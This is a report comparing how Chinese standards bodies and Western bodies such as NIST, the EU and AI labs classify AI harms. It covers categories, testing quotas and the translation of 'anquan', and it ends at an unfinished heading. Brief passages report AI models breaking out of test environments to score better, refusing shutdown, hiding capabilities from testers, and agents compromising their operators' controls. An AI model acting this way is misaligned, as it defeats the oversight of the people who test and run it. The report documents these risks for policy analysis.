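# What Chinese and Western AI harm taxonomies each track and omit

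## What a harm taxonomy is, and when it leaves something out

A harm taxonomy is a published list that sorts the harms AI may cause into categories. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies write these lists, and testers, regulators and customers use them. The Chinese lists overlap a good deal with those from the United States, the European Union and the large Western AI companies, but each side has entries that the other lacks or treats as part of another entry.

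In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of China's far west. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named no programmes and replied with a template about the government's work to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but steered towards government-sponsored ones.

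China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It lists 31 safety risks, including content that undermines national unity. A set of sample test questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, puts Uyghur cultural preservation under that heading, so a plain list of exchange programmes on the subject may count as a safety failure in China. The nearest American counterpart is the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Such a list falls into none of its twelve risk categories.

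Refusing outright would not have been safe for the Chinese firms either. The standard, GB/T 45654, also requires a provider to keep at least 500 test questions that its model should *not* refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, ethnic groups, culture and history. A model that may neither decline the question nor give the wrong kind of answer has few options, and one of them is a template about the government's good work. This explanation fits the replies, but it is a guess.

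### What the lists are for

GB/T 45654 requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks on its list. Each of the 17 risks to do with "socialist core values" or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The model passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks, so a harm outside the list cannot lower the score, however serious it is.

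Providers must also use the same list to screen training data and decide when to suspend users. They must discard a data source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", which the standard defines mainly by reference to 29 of the 31 risks. They must also suspend users who repeatedly enter such material past a limit the provider sets.

In Europe, the important term is "systemic risk". The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that providers who sign must identify, assess, mitigate and report such risks. They must also decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether those risks are acceptable, according to the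 text that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, presents alongside the companies' own policies. Under this chapter, a harm that does not count as systemic is not a reason to hold a model back.

There are several ways to sort the same harms:

- By cause. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the main Chinese guidance document, opens its list with flaws in the technology itself, such as invented facts, poisoned training data and faulty chips.
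- By route. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, separates malicious use from malfunction.
- By victim. One group of risks in GB/T 45654 consists of injuries to other people's rights: their health, likeness, reputation, privacy.
- By severity. Google DeepMind aims to address risks in proportion to how severe they are, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, put it.

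Two lists can therefore look very different and still cover the same harms. For example, two documents from the same Chinese committee classify discrimination differently. Framework 3.0 lists bias and discrimination as a defect of algorithms, and again as one result of badly labelled training data. The standard GB/T 45654 has nine entries for discrimination, sorted by ground: ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, and a remainder. The larger number of entries is very little evidence that the standard gives discrimination more weight than the framework does.

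One event can also appear twice in a single list. Framework 3.0 describes models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems to score better. It classes this as a flaw in the model, because the behaviour departs from what people expected. Under harms in use, it also lists advanced models breaking out of test environments and connecting to outside networks as a threat to cybersecurity. Neither placement is wrong, since the first goes by cause and the second by what is harmed.

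### Anquan

Translation adds another difficulty. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety", which in English suggests protection against accidents, and "security", which suggests protection against enemies. Translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose between the two each time the word appears.

The Chinese text of TC260's first framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, uses the word *anquan* throughout, but the official English version translates it as both "safety" and "security". The English title uses "safety", the first principle calls for a vision of "sustainable security" and for equal emphasis on development and security, and two lines later the text refers to "safety risks". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a legal news service's notice published when the framework came out, called it a "safety" framework in the headline and a "Security Governance Framework"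 in the summary.

GB/T 45654 has the same problem in reverse. Its Chinese drafters gave it an English title with "security" in it, but the translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" for most of the text, reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. That choice is reasonable for most of the document, but it fits poorly with the first risk listed, incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, which an English reader would class as a matter of state security.

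*Anquan* can even cover the use of AI for protection. A Chinese think tank's white paper, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation*, defines "AI security" to include promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity and public safety. Under that definition, the authorities' using more AI can be part of making AI secure, which few Western readers would expect "AI safety" to include.

The choice of word affects how much agreement people see between the two sides. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as a sign of strong similarity between Chinese and international thinking about catastrophic risk. Colville responds that ten of the seventeen also contributed to GB/T 45654, so the pledge probably uses the word as the standard does, with political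 security first. Both could be partly right. The word is broad enough to cover both runaway AI and dissent, and only the entries under it show which of them a given document is about.

### Who writes the lists, and with what force

TC260, China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, writes AI safety standards. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and generative AI. NIST sets technical standards and guidance in the United States but does not regulate AI companies. The EU passes laws, including the AI Act, which its Code of Practice supports. The large Western labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish their own documents on dangerous capabilities, and Chinese firms and laboratories have their own policies.

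These texts differ greatly in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding law, as are China's 2023 Interim Measures, which directly govern generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* treats the TC260 requirements that preceded GB/T 45654 as supporting documents that make the Measures more specific and practical.

In China, a technical standard numbered GB is mandatory and one numbered GB/T is recommended. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a vendor's compliance guide, lists four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, and only the one on labelling AI-made content is mandatory. GB/T 45654 is therefore only recommended, but it carries more weight than that status suggests because one of its declared purposes is to support the filing of AI services, and no company may legally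 launch a public model in China without filing it with the CAC. CSET's translators doubt that officials can strictly apply the standard's more demanding clauses, given how fast-moving and competitive the Chinese market is.

Guidance ranks below the standards and includes all three versions of TC260's framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators something to measure companies against (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). NIST's framework is also voluntary, according to its generative AI profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024).

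Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, liken the second Chinese framework to NIST's, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They have some evidence for this. Within four months of publishing its first framework, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after publishing the second, it was inviting organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

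Company policies are the least binding. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A usage policy lists what customers may not do. A company can rewrite either when it likes, unless a law holds it to what it has published.

### Four grades of coverage

Most of the differences between these lists are not simple omissions, so this report uses four terms. A taxonomy *names* a harm if it has an entry for that harm. It *folds in* a harm that appears only as a part or an example of another entry. A harm is *covered by other law* if the taxonomy doesn't include it but another public instrument in the same jurisdiction deals with it. A harm is *absent* if none of these applies.

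AI's environmental harm is a fair test of the scheme because it divides China and the West less than politics does. A United Nations University report of June 2026 projects that by 2030 the data centres behind AI will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and water equal to the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people. *AI热潮背后是昂贵的地球资源账单* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, also notes that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint by about 72% on average, but can multiply water use more than thirtyfold and land use a hundredfold. A taxonomy that mentioned only carbon would therefore include environmental harm but omit the water and land use.

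One of the twelve categories in NIST's profile is "Environmental Impacts," which covers the heavy use of computing power and the damage to ecosystems that may follow.

TC260's second framework (2025) is harder to grade, because the harm has to be stated first, and fairly narrowly. The framework warns that disorderly building of computing infrastructure is speeding up the consumption of electricity, land and water, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. The entry is about upsetting the balance between supply and demand for resources, and it mentions green, low-carbon development. It therefore names the using up of resources as a harm, but treats damage to nature as part of a concern about supply.

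Whether a taxonomy leaves something out can also depend on the edition. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, finds no class for wide social and environmental effects in the first framework, and Jiang also dates that class to the second. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the first framework already had one, which included data-centre electricity. SESEC and Jiang are probably right, since SESEC compares the two editions class by class. By 2026, the introduction to Framework 3.0's list of risks explicitly mentions effects on the ecological environment.

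None of the 31 risks in GB/T 45654 concerns the environment, but China addresses the matter in its state planning. As 李 (2026) explains for the general public in *2026网安周｜直面隐性环境代价，促进数绿协同发展*, the state has included energy saving in data centres in its national planning, and a project called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" moves power-hungry work to regions with more energy to spare. The standard's grade is therefore "covered by other law", with "law" used loosely to include state planning.

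Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* omits the harm from the electricity used to run AI models. The document covers severe risks that arise from what the most advanced models can do, and electricity use is a different kind of problem. The omission follows from the document's purpose and isn't evidence of what the company thinks about its data centres.

### "Chinese" and "Western"

Both labels are convenient but misleading. "Western" covers a voluntary American profile that any organisation can apply to any generative AI, a European chapter that concerns only models with systemic risk, and companies that write their own, differing rules. The companies are not all Western. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. They include Naver from South Korea and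 G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developers.

Chinese documents can reflect a company's own choices as well as state policy. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft GB/T 45654, one of the state's lists, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. But companies also keep internal safety tests, which vary, and the three chatbots did not all give the same answer about Uyghur culture.

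The state's documents also differ from one another. Framework 3.0 warns of models that refuse to shut down when told to and hide their capabilities from testers. GB/T 45654, a standard that the same committee oversees, lists 31 risks but not this one. Someone who read only the standard would conclude that China overlooks loss of control, meaning AI that acts outside human direction and that people cannot readily correct or stop. The framework alone might give the impression that Chinese companies must test for this risk before a launch, but GB/T 45654 does not require it.

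## How Chinese standards bodies and firms sort AI risks

TC260 oversees two lists of AI risks. Its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers risks ranging from faulty chips to effects on the labour market, and is the better guide to what Chinese officials and their advisers worry about. The national standard GB/T 45654 is the better guide to what they measure. It is much narrower and deals mainly with what a chatbot or image generator produces, but companies test their services against it before filing them with the CAC.

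### Framework 1.0: flaws and uses

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) divides AI risks into two classes, each with thirteen entries. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, and application risks come from how people use it.

TC260 sorts the inherent risks by component. Six concern models and algorithms: reasoning nobody can explain, bias, weak robustness (performance that drops when conditions change), model theft or tampering, invented facts, and inputs designed to fool the model. Four concern data: illegal collection, harmful or poisoned content, careless labelling, and leaks. The other three concern the surrounding system: flaws and backdoors in development tools, attacks on computing infrastructure, and supply chain risks.

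The application risks go by where the harm lands:

- Cyberspace has five entries: harmful or false content; AI output that people mistake for the real thing, or that defeats face and voice recognition; staff who type their employer's secrets into a chatbot; help with cyberattacks; and flaws that pass from a foundation model into the products others build on it.
- The real world has three: failures in sectors such as finance, energy and transport; help with crime; and misuse of knowledge that has both civilian and military uses.
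- Cognition has two: "information cocoons", in which people see only what matches their profile, and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion.
- Ethics has three: deeper discrimination and a wider gap in access to AI, disruption of the traditional social order, and AI that escapes human control.

The ethics domain oddly groups machines seizing power with changing attitudes towards employment and having children. This is probably because slow, society-wide effects didn't fit naturally into either of the scheme's two classes, and the next edition supports this reading.

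The official text confirms that this edition had no class for wide social and environmental effects, and none of its 26 entries mentions data centres' electricity use. As Geopolitechs said, the edition touched on changes to work and AI becoming self-aware, but it put both in the ethics domain.

The framework pairs its risks with countermeasures, but in the first edition not every risk had a specific one. The five cyberspace risks, for example, shared two technical measures, one to protect a running model from interference and one to safeguard sensitive data in its output.

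### Framework 2.0: a third class, and grades

The second edition came out on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the CAC announcement. The new edition added a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. SESEC gives job replacement, pressure on resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation as examples. The first edition had classed some of these as ethical risks a year earlier.

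Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the second edition and 26 in the first, so the revision mostly rearranged entries and added detail. Their main example of new content is open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A defect in such a model can spread to every product that developers build from it, and criminals can retrain it for their own ends. They call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. That seems right for criminal retraining, but the first edition already had an entry for flaws that spread when developers reuse a foundation model.

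Sheehan and Singer point out that the framework's only remedy for flaws inherited from foundation and open-source models is a recommendation to assess more thoroughly how those flaws spread.

TC260 also reorganised its practical advice, which the first edition divided among developers, service providers and users. The second edition arranges it by stage (research, deployment, operation and use) and contains more than thirty measures by Geopolitechs' count.

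Framework 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. SESEC lists three factors (the setting in which the AI is used, how capable it is, and how widely it is used) and five levels, from low to extremely serious. The same tendency to invent facts would presumably get a higher grade in a diagnostic system used by many hospitals than in a small firm's slogan generator. Because the factors depend on the application, they do not produce a fixed ranking of the listed risks, such as whether TC260 considers discrimination worse than data leaks.

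Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and somewhat bureaucratic, and TC260 leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it. SESEC identifies the national standard meant to make the scheme more precise as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. TC260 was recruiting drafters for the standard in 2025, and a draft followed in July 2026.

### Framework 3.0: agents and robots

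TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technical Support Centre among the drafters, alongside research institutes and companies. The new edition keeps the three classes, although the official English version labels the third "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

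The classification fills about eleven pages of the Chinese text: three for inherent risks, six for application risks and two for derivative risks. TC260 begins with these seven groups:

| Class | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models | Invented facts; unreliable safety mechanisms; injection attacks; behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Inherent | Algorithms | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness |
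| Inherent | Data | Improper content; unclear sources; faulty labelling; poisoning; irregular handling; false information about individuals; defects in synthetic data |
| Inherent | Computing facilities and operating environment | Computing power; software components; supply chain |
| Application | Agents | Identity and permissions; reasoning and planning; tool use; memory |
| Application | Embodied AI | Perception; physical action; contact with people; group coordination |
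| Application | Cybersecurity | Spread of attack capability; lagging defences; autonomous attacks |

These groups hold 28 entries, about as many as the entire second edition. The rest of the application class comes after them, followed by the derivative class. In its introduction to the list, TC260 describes derivative risks as effects on social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms, and says AI might even escape human control.

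The groups for agents and embodied AI are the most visible change. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a file system. Embodied AI is AI with a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving car. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar whom 央视新闻 interviewed about the release, said these now have their own groups because people in the internet era projected real-world activity into virtual space, while agents' actions in virtual space now affect the real world. China Daily's English excerpts from the interview, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), date the shift to when models moved from answering questions to performing tasks.

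TC260 divides agent risks by the parts of an agent. Identity and permissions covers stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive access rights. Reasoning and planning covers an agent that misreads its instructions, strays from its task or has its goal hijacked. Tool use covers tools that an attacker has taken over and false data that a tool returns. Memory covers information that the agent should have deleted, that has become distorted or contaminated, or that is stolen.

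This arrangement suits engineers, who can check one component at a time, but makes it harder to compare lists by the harm done to people. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the cause may be excessive access, a misread instruction or a compromised tool. The framework has a separate entry for each cause, but none in this group for the loss of files itself.

The entries for embodied AI are ordered similarly, from sensing to acting to working in groups, but they include more detail about the victims. A robot that misjudges its surroundings may injure someone or disrupt production. Robots used for care or companionship may cause psychological harm, or accidents for which nobody can establish responsibility. In a warehouse or a fleet of connected vehicles, one faulty machine may set off a chain of failures.

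The inherent class grew from thirteen entries in the first edition to seventeen. Its data group grew from four to seven, with new entries for false information about individuals and for synthetic data (data generated by a model). Poor-quality synthetic data can make later models less accurate, and attackers may be able to recover the original records from synthetic data. Poisoning now includes tampering with the web pages, document libraries and agent memories that a model consults after training.

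The entry on unreliable safety mechanisms covers both closed and open models. Only the developer of a closed model designs its safety rules, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. Users may remove the protections from an open model, and no developer can repair every copy. Western readers may be surprised that the entry lists a company's sole control over its safety rules as a danger. Chinese developers release many open models, which might explain why the entry criticizes both kinds, though its criticisms of closed models are reasonable regardless.

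Three appendices follow the main text, on grading, agents and trustworthy AI. The agents appendix sets out a separate framework for managing agents and takes up about nine pages, nearly as many as the whole classification of risks. In the grading appendix, which is about three pages long, TC260 still grades risks by setting, capability and scale, as it did in 2025, and matches countermeasures to the grade.

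The framework lists several risks that officials do not yet consider properly tested. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped draft the third edition, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing was still missing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. All three correspond to entries in the framework's inherent class. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended remedy as a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

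### From the 2023 measures to the national standard

China's binding rules for generative AI began with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023. The six included the ministries responsible for industry, education and the police, as well as the broadcasting regulator. The broadcasting regulator's involvement makes sense if the government sees a chatbot partly as a publisher.

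TC260 turned these rules into technical requirements, first in a technical document published in February 2024 and then in a draft national standard that May. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final standard, GB/T 45654, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

The standard applies to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public. It mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This focus helps explain how the list is weighted, since a tool for designing machine parts could fail badly without influencing public opinion.

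Its 31 risks fall into five groups, and the minimum amount of testing varies by group:

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | None set | 20 | None set |
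| Failure to meet the needs of particular services | 2 | None set | 20 | None set |

The first group covers violence, pornography and false information as well as threats to the state, so it is broader than its political name suggests. Commercial violations include infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets and competing unfairly. The fourth group covers risks to individuals' health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information.

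The last group applies to services that need higher standards, such as medical information, psychological counselling, finance and critical infrastructure. Its two risks are content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion, and content that has no gross errors but does not help the user. Few lists of AI harms would count an unhelpful answer as a safety risk, but in a medical or counselling service it may leave someone without help they need.

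Four of the five groups end with a catch-all for other similar content or conduct. The first group's catch-all covers anything else that laws and regulations prohibit, so a new legal ban can enlarge the list without any change to the standard.

### How a category becomes a test

Health-based discrimination, one of the nine entries in the second group, is a good example of how this works in practice. GB/T 45654 takes a provider through roughly these steps:

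1. The provider writes procedures and criteria for recognising the risk in the model's answers.
2. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 100 for this risk, and updates it every week.
3. It filters all its training data, using methods such as keywords, automatic classifiers and human spot checks. For each type of data, such as text or images, people then check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data must reach 98%.
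4. It writes at least 50 questions that could draw discriminatory answers about health from the model. They go into a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover every language and medium that the service supports. The provider updates the bank every month.
5. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and judge the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 for judgement by keywords, classifiers or similar tools. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
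6. The provider writes at least 20 questions about health-based discrimination that the model should refuse, and at least 20 about health that it should answer. These belong to two separate banks of at least 500 questions each. From samples of at least 300, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions meant for refusal and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
7. The results support the provider's filing with the CAC. Regulators and outside testing bodies can use the same methods, and the provider must assess the model again after an important update.

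Because of the sixth step, a company cannot pass by having its model decline one sensitive subject after another.

Privacy violations get much less attention, as the table shows. The standard's minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 test questions, and 850 of them, or three-quarters, concern the first two groups. A provider needs 2,000 questions in total and can choose how to distribute the other 870.

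These minimums are better evidence of priorities than the number of entries in each group. The discrimination group has one more entry than the group headed by subversion of the state, but it requires only half as many keywords per entry.

On paper, the test is even weaker than the standard's "recommended" status suggests. The list of 31 risks and the testing methods are both in appendices marked "for reference". The 90% requirement is in the main text, but it refers to that list for the risks it covers.

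### What can still pass

The standard sets a pass mark for the sample as a whole, not for each risk. Suppose a provider has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on age discrimination. A model that answered all 50 badly and everything else well would be expected to score 97.5%. A model that failed every question on ten risks with 20 questions each would score about 90%, which is the pass mark.

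The refusal test has a similar weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in a bank cover one risk, a model could answer all 20 when it should refuse and still pass by refusing the other 480, or 96% of the bank. Random sampling would shift these figures slightly in an actual test. Regulators may also examine individual answers more closely than the pass rate requires, especially on political subjects. Even so, the standard can name a harm without requiring a model to perform well on it.

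The standard's main text covers some harms that are not among the 31. Providers must check for backdoors and monitor for injection attacks, which use hidden or misleading instructions to make a model misbehave. They must keep the training environment separate from the environment that serves users, to prevent leaks. Services suitable for children must let guardians limit how long children use them. For most of these requirements, testers inspect documents and functions rather than scoring the model's answers.

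Anyone comparing only the standard's list of risks with a Western one would therefore overstate what China omits.

The standard has no requirements specific to AI agents, such as systems that book flights, change databases or operate machines. It does require additional protection where a generative service supports automatic control, which may cover some robots. But the main test scores the content of answers, and an agent can do damage without producing objectionable content. This part of the filing test therefore does not yet reflect the 2026 additions to the framework.

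### Companies and research institutes

Chinese companies helped write the list they test their models against. GB/T 45654 names 41 drafting organisations, and more than half are companies. Besides the four mentioned in the previous section, they include the model developers MiniMax, 01.AI and iFlytek, the payments company Ant, the video platform Kuaishou and the phone maker Oppo. Tencent and Zhipu AI are not listed. Companies were also involved in the voluntary framework, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of its second edition.

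A standard's list of drafters does not show who proposed what, which makes it hard to separate a company's view of AI risk from the state's. A company may have argued for an entry that now binds its competitors, or accepted one it would not have chosen.

The standard also determines much of a provider's internal list. Besides the test questions, the provider needs classifiers that cover all 31 risks. Its rules for labelling safety data should cover them too, although the assessment treats that as optional. For services within the standard's scope, a company that follows it therefore uses the state's categories in its tests and, because it must suspend repeat offenders, in its rules for customers.

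The state's categories are a minimum, and companies can add to them. A company could devote the 870 questions that the standard leaves open to dangerous chemistry, emotional dependence or anything else it considers important, or to more political questions if it thinks a failure there would be the most damaging. Two companies that both meet the minimum can therefore have quite different priorities.

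Industry work can also feed into state standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that industry bodies could collect cases, share incident reports and bring customers and security companies together to write group standards. Some of that work could then become industry or national standards. If this happens with AI agents, companies may define many of the failures that regulators later test for.

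The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) in January as a framework for industry practice. The report builds on the institute's earlier publications, including a 2022 AI safety framework and a 2024 report on managing AI risks. The 2022 framework came out two years before TC260's first, and the new report is more than a commentary on TC260's work.

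In its preface, CAICT argues for AI safety on mostly practical grounds. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, called for AI to spread throughout the economy and society, and CAICT says this growth can last only if safety is part of it. It considers AI safety harder to manage than conventional cybersecurity or data security, because the sources of risk are more varied, defences are still experimental and testing is more difficult. CAICT concludes that companies need a systematic plan of action and a view of safety that changes with the technology.

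## How NIST, the EU and Western labs sort AI risks

Western governments have no counterpart to China's GB/T 45654, a single list of risks that companies test their models against before launch. NIST lists a broad range of harms and lets each organisation decide which to act on. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how strictly it regulates them, and adds separate rules for the most capable models. The labs have rules for their customers and, in other documents, short lists of capabilities that could delay a release. A harm missing from one of these documents often appears in another, so any comparison with China depends heavily on which documents are used.

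### NIST's framework: harms by victim

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for use in any sector. It defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and groups possible harms by who or what suffers them:

- People: damage to a person's rights, liberties or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society as a whole.
- Organisations: disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation.
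- Ecosystems: harm to the global financial system, to supply chains or to the natural environment.

The first negative impact mentioned in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, is a threat to civil liberties and rights.

TC260's framework lists bias, weak robustness and poor explainability as risks, while NIST treats the same subjects as qualities to aim for. The full text of NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which are, broadly, reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST warns that these can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data is sparse, which can in turn affect how fairly it treats people. These characteristics are not in NIST's list of harms, so comparing only the two lists of harms would give the false impression that NIST overlooks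 opaque models.

Unlike the Chinese standard, which has a 90% pass mark, NIST's framework sets no level of acceptable risk, because NIST thinks the right level depends on the application and the organisation. Where no law or sector guideline sets one, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable level themselves.

The framework's one firm rule is that if severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation itself judges whether the risk is catastrophic, and adopting the framework is voluntary.

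### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's profile for generative AI, from July 2024, is easier to set beside the Chinese lists because it has named categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements, made confidently, that mislead users |
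| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, hatred, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data Privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data, including identifying people in anonymous records |
| Environmental Impacts | Heavy use of computing power and the resulting damage to ecosystems |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
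| Human-AI Configuration | Too much trust in AI, unwarranted aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it |
| Information Integrity | Content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, and large-scale disinformation |
| Information Security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets |
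| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Abusive imagery, including sexual images of children and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Data and components from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace |

The categories appear alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate importance. GB/T 45654, by contrast, lists incitement to subvert the state first and calls for extra testing for the whole group of risks that includes it.

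In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group its twelve risk categories: malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society. Data privacy appears in all three groups. Over-reliance and emotional entanglement come under misuse, which is an odd label for merely trusting a chatbot too much.

NIST also had to decide what counts as harm when an AI system works better for one group than for another. Because people may disagree about the right baseline, the profile concentrates on examples where someone ends up worse off than they would have been without AI. These examples are hard to dispute, though they mostly leave out systems that help everyone but help some people much less.

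About ten pages of the profile describe the risks, and roughly thirty-five list suggested actions. Most of the suggestions concern governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents, because NIST had limited its public working group to those four subjects. The amount of advice on a risk therefore partly reflects the scope NIST set for the group.

The profile covers only risks for which NIST saw evidence in mid-2024 and leaves out speculative ones that might come with more advanced systems. This is probably why loss of control is not one of its twelve categories. NIST did not apply the rule very evenly. It gave weapons a category, even though the profile discusses them largely as a future danger and the research it cites on biological attacks found that the chatbots of the time offered minimal help beyond a search engine.

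### A revision in progress

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This instruction is in the plan's section on free speech, which also calls for AI bought by the federal government to reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas".

The instruction's effect on the list of harms is hard to predict. It names the framework but not the generative AI profile, which lists large-scale misinformation. Some of the framework's language on diversity concerns the people who manage risk, whom NIST would like to come from varied backgrounds and disciplines, so deleting it would remove no harm from the list. The entry for the natural environment could also stay, since it need not mention climate change. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile as well, Information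 Integrity would be the most likely of the twelve categories to be affected.

NIST did not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is under way and repeats the White House's instruction. The text below the notice still describes risks to society, the environment and the planet. The 2023 framework therefore remains the one to compare with China's, although some of its wording may change.

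NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's later publications use the new term for AI in general, not only for hypothetical systems that surpass the best human minds. NIST has also renamed its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

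In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It has a category that the 2024 profile lacks, the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. NIST set aside this harm, or something very close to it, as speculative in 2024, but the new guidance includes a procedure for responding to it.

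Three publications followed in November. In *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A week later NIST (2026) issued a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a new index for attacks on agents. Its categories include the stage of the attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST seeks comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives its users.

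NIST's recent publications mostly concern security, agents and severe misuse. They add much less on bias, misinformation and the environment, which the older documents still cover.

### The AI Act sorts uses

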